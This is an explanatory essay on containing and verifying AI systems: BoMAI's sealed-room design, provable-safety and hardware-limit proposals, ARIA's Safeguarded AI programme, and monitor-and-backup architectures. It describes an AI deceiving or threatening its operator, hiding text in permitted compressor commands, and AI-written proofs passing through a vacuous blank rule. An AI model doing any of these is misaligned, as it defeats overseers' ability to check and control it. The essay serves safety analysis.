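Under these assumptions, Theorem 5 shows that as *β* approaches zero, the probability that the agent's preferred model is "benign" in every episode after some point approaches 1. In a benign model, the outside effects of an episode's actions don't influence that episode's reward. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while asking the mentor for help less and less often.

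Theorem 5 doesn't give the number of episodes that must pass first. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

The memory assumption has only slight support. Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs tended to use larger neural networks for larger tasks. But the two largest tasks were the same size by their measure, and the network for one was four times as wide as the network for the other. They say the comparison suggests that others could test the assumption, and do not claim to have settled it.

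They also sketch the room, where the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. A metal cage blocks radio waves. If sensors detect air leaking into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation, with the operator inside. The hardest part is the glass box's support, because it can carry vibrations. They suggest cancelling these with opposing sound waves but leave the detailed engineering unsolved.

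The design requires a list of every way information can travel. The proposed list contains vibrations through matter, pieces of matter, light and gravitational waves. The design also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction using only their body and clothes. The search for pathways is far more thorough than most factories would attempt, but the protection still depends on the list being complete.

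No one could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable". In a journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) hope that, with proper analysis, designers could carry its safety features over to practical systems. The most useful of these may be the door, which blocks the agent's influence during the episode, as an ordinary interlock would, and also removes a reason to seek influence afterwards.

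### What do the main proposals say about hardware?

Dalrymple and colleagues give physical containment a small role. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is "agnostic" about how, or whether, anyone boxes the AI in, because a good enough model and proof should be sufficient. But they also expect the verifier to approve every output before it reaches the world, which is a form of containment, and the definition doesn't specify what would stop an output from bypassing the verifier.

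Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Designers could therefore set precise limits on actions and require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a proof with each recommendation. Cheap, very reliable hardware could check the proofs.

In this approach, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers start with simple sensors, actuators, memory devices and processors. Each comes with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a guarantee that it will reveal failure or tampering. Engineers then combine these parts into larger systems and verify those too. This is meant to stop attackers from using physical weaknesses in the hardware to get into formally verified software. In some memory chips, for example, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data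 in the next row.

Possible products that combine hardware-enforced limits with proofs include a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time. Dalrymple and colleagues regard such devices as promising early goals because they don't need a complicated model of the world.

The claim that computation is harmless until it leads to an action is not entirely clear, because a running computer also draws power and gives off heat and radio waves. The evolved circuits depended on effects like these. A proof about the computer's intended outputs would not cover these effects unless its model included them.

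The largest public attempt to develop this kind of proof is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. One possible use was balancing the electricity grid.

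The programme has since changed direction because of the speed of progress in AI, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA cancelled its call for teams to develop a general-purpose gatekeeper workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, set out the current plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). The plan moves £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme is focusing first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

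ARIA's new tools are for writing models, specifications and proofs, and for helping people check them. The plan mentions hardware security and the control of physical equipment as possible applications, but physical restriction is not one of its main methods. The closest method is run-time monitoring, which compares the equipment's behavior with the model's predictions.

Bloomfield and Rushby rely much more on conventional protection. They argue that critical systems may need to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that engineers don't understand AI well enough to justify claiming that it is this reliable. They would therefore surround the AI with simpler guards.

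Some of those guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which conventional software does poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby would put further guards around that one, ending with conventional devices. A relief valve doesn't need AI because the pressure acts on it directly, but a simple mechanical device like this can't recognise a child in front of a car.

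### Does the model have to be exact?

Critics object that a proof describes a model, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, quotes Andrew Dickson, who points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only its software, not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the lander's computer.

Defenders reply that a model can be right without being exact. A model might consist only of the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the real temperature always does, a proof based on that claim is sound, even though the model can't predict the temperature at any given moment. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and usually some things that can't.

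A physical cap makes such a model easier to justify. If the compressor's inlet pipe cannot carry enough air to raise the pressure by more than 0.1 bar a second, the model's assumption about filling holds even if the motor's controller goes wrong. But even a generous estimate of the filling rate does not account for other problems, such as rust.

A further difficulty, according to Zou (2026) in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, is that models learned from data often leave out the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim. In Zou's example, a model has learned that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know what would happen if visibility got worse during a particular journey, or if the car's sensors became less reliable.

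Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for people to model accurately. This inference seems hasty, because a safety proof has to cover every relevant effect in advance, while an AI carrying out a plan has to predict the effects of one course of action and can correct its mistakes along the way. An AI with a careless plan can also cause an accident without predicting anything well.

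A more practical reply is to watch for errors and keep a backup ready. In the black-box simplex architecture, for example, a capable controller runs the equipment while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier checks only that, after the next few steps, the cautious controller could still bring the equipment back to safety. This is much easier than proving that the capable controller will always be safe, but the backup must work from whatever state the equipment has reached.

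An interlock with its own sensor can be a crude version of such a monitor and backup. The compressor's owner could also fit an ultrasonic gauge that stops the motor if the steel wall gets too thin. That would deal with rust, but only if somebody had anticipated that rust could be a problem.

### Limits come from models too

The same objection applies to the hardware, whose limits may be wrong if the models behind them are wrong. An engineer chooses a relief valve using a model of how fast air flows through it, and the actuator-limit theorems begin with equations for the plant.

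The usual answer is that hardware limits can be analysed with a simpler model than the planner. A relief valve's designer has to predict only the greatest flow into the tank, not the planner's commands. An inspector can also test the valve directly.

A proof and a hardware limit can share a mistake. Suppose the person who builds the proof's model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing a serious hazard, and so does the engineer who designs the hardware. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of the mistakes are shared, perhaps because both people trained on the same kind of plant, both miss it about once in 900. A hardware limit therefore adds most when its designer starts from different assumptions, for example by asking what could burst the tank instead of what the planner might do.

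### The people who read the output

BoMAI's operator eventually leaves the room, and may remember everything on the screen. One danger Cohen and colleagues consider is that the agent, which earns its reward by being convincing, might deceive the operator with a faulty answer. They think people could discover such mistakes and improve the procedure, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. That works for a flawed essay, but a faulty design for a chemical plant might kill someone before anybody noticed.

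The agent might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. This seems right if the operator recognises the threat and stays calm, but it is less reassuring if the operator doesn't realise that a seemingly helpful instruction is harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including people in the proof by having the world model list many ways a person might act and having the verifier check the plan against all of them. If the workshop's staff might follow any advice, few plans would pass this test on their own. Limits on the equipment, such as the relief valve, would help because they apply to a misled worker as well as to the planner.

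Moon and Varshney leave this problem to other methods. Their policies can restrict which actions the AI takes and the details of those actions, but can't prevent it from making false or manipulative statements.

### What does a narrow interface give up?

Containment verification gives a stronger guarantee when the list of permitted actions is narrower. If the AI is permitted to run any command on a computer, the proof establishes little about what it can do. Moon and Varshney see this as a reason to design narrow interfaces. But narrow interfaces also make a general AI less useful, because much of its value comes from tasks nobody listed in advance. For example, a planner that can only switch the compressor on and off cannot explain why the air is damp or order a new filter.

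An AI can do some valuable work through a narrow interface. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) and adds the results to a library. It needs no internet connection or general conversation with people.

Even a narrow interface can carry hidden information. The defence of guaranteed safe AI discusses the worry that a very intelligent AI could hide dangerous effects in outputs that pass the verifier. In principle, an hour of the compressor's on-or-off commands could encode about 450 characters of text. Someone would have to watch the motor and know the code to read it, so the danger is remote in a small workshop. It matters more if another AI system can read the motor's record. Limiting the compressor to less frequent switching would reduce how much text the commands could carry, but would also make the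 compressor less responsive.

### When proofs become easy to produce

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that formally proving even fairly simple properties of software is a heavy burden, and hoped that AI could take over much of the specialist work. AI systems now produce very large machine-checked proofs. A small checking program can confirm that each step is valid, so a person doesn't have to follow every line.

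This makes ambitious safety proofs more practical, but it does not show that their assumptions are true. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully. Part of ARIA's programme aims to help them, for instance by finding hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

Moon and Varshney's experiment shows how a valid proof can fail to prove what matters. They used AI models to write the specifications and proofs for two small agent programs, in four runs in total. The proof tool took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each path through the programs, and every final proof passed. Earlier tests were also meant to reject specifications that were empty or too weak.

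One program performed actions that did not match the standard template for safety rules. When the AI could see the program's code, it left the relevant part of the template blank. The rule was true only because it applied to nothing, yet it passed every test. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that each rule covers something the program can do. Engineers using a model of physical equipment would also have to compare its predictions with measurements from the real plant.
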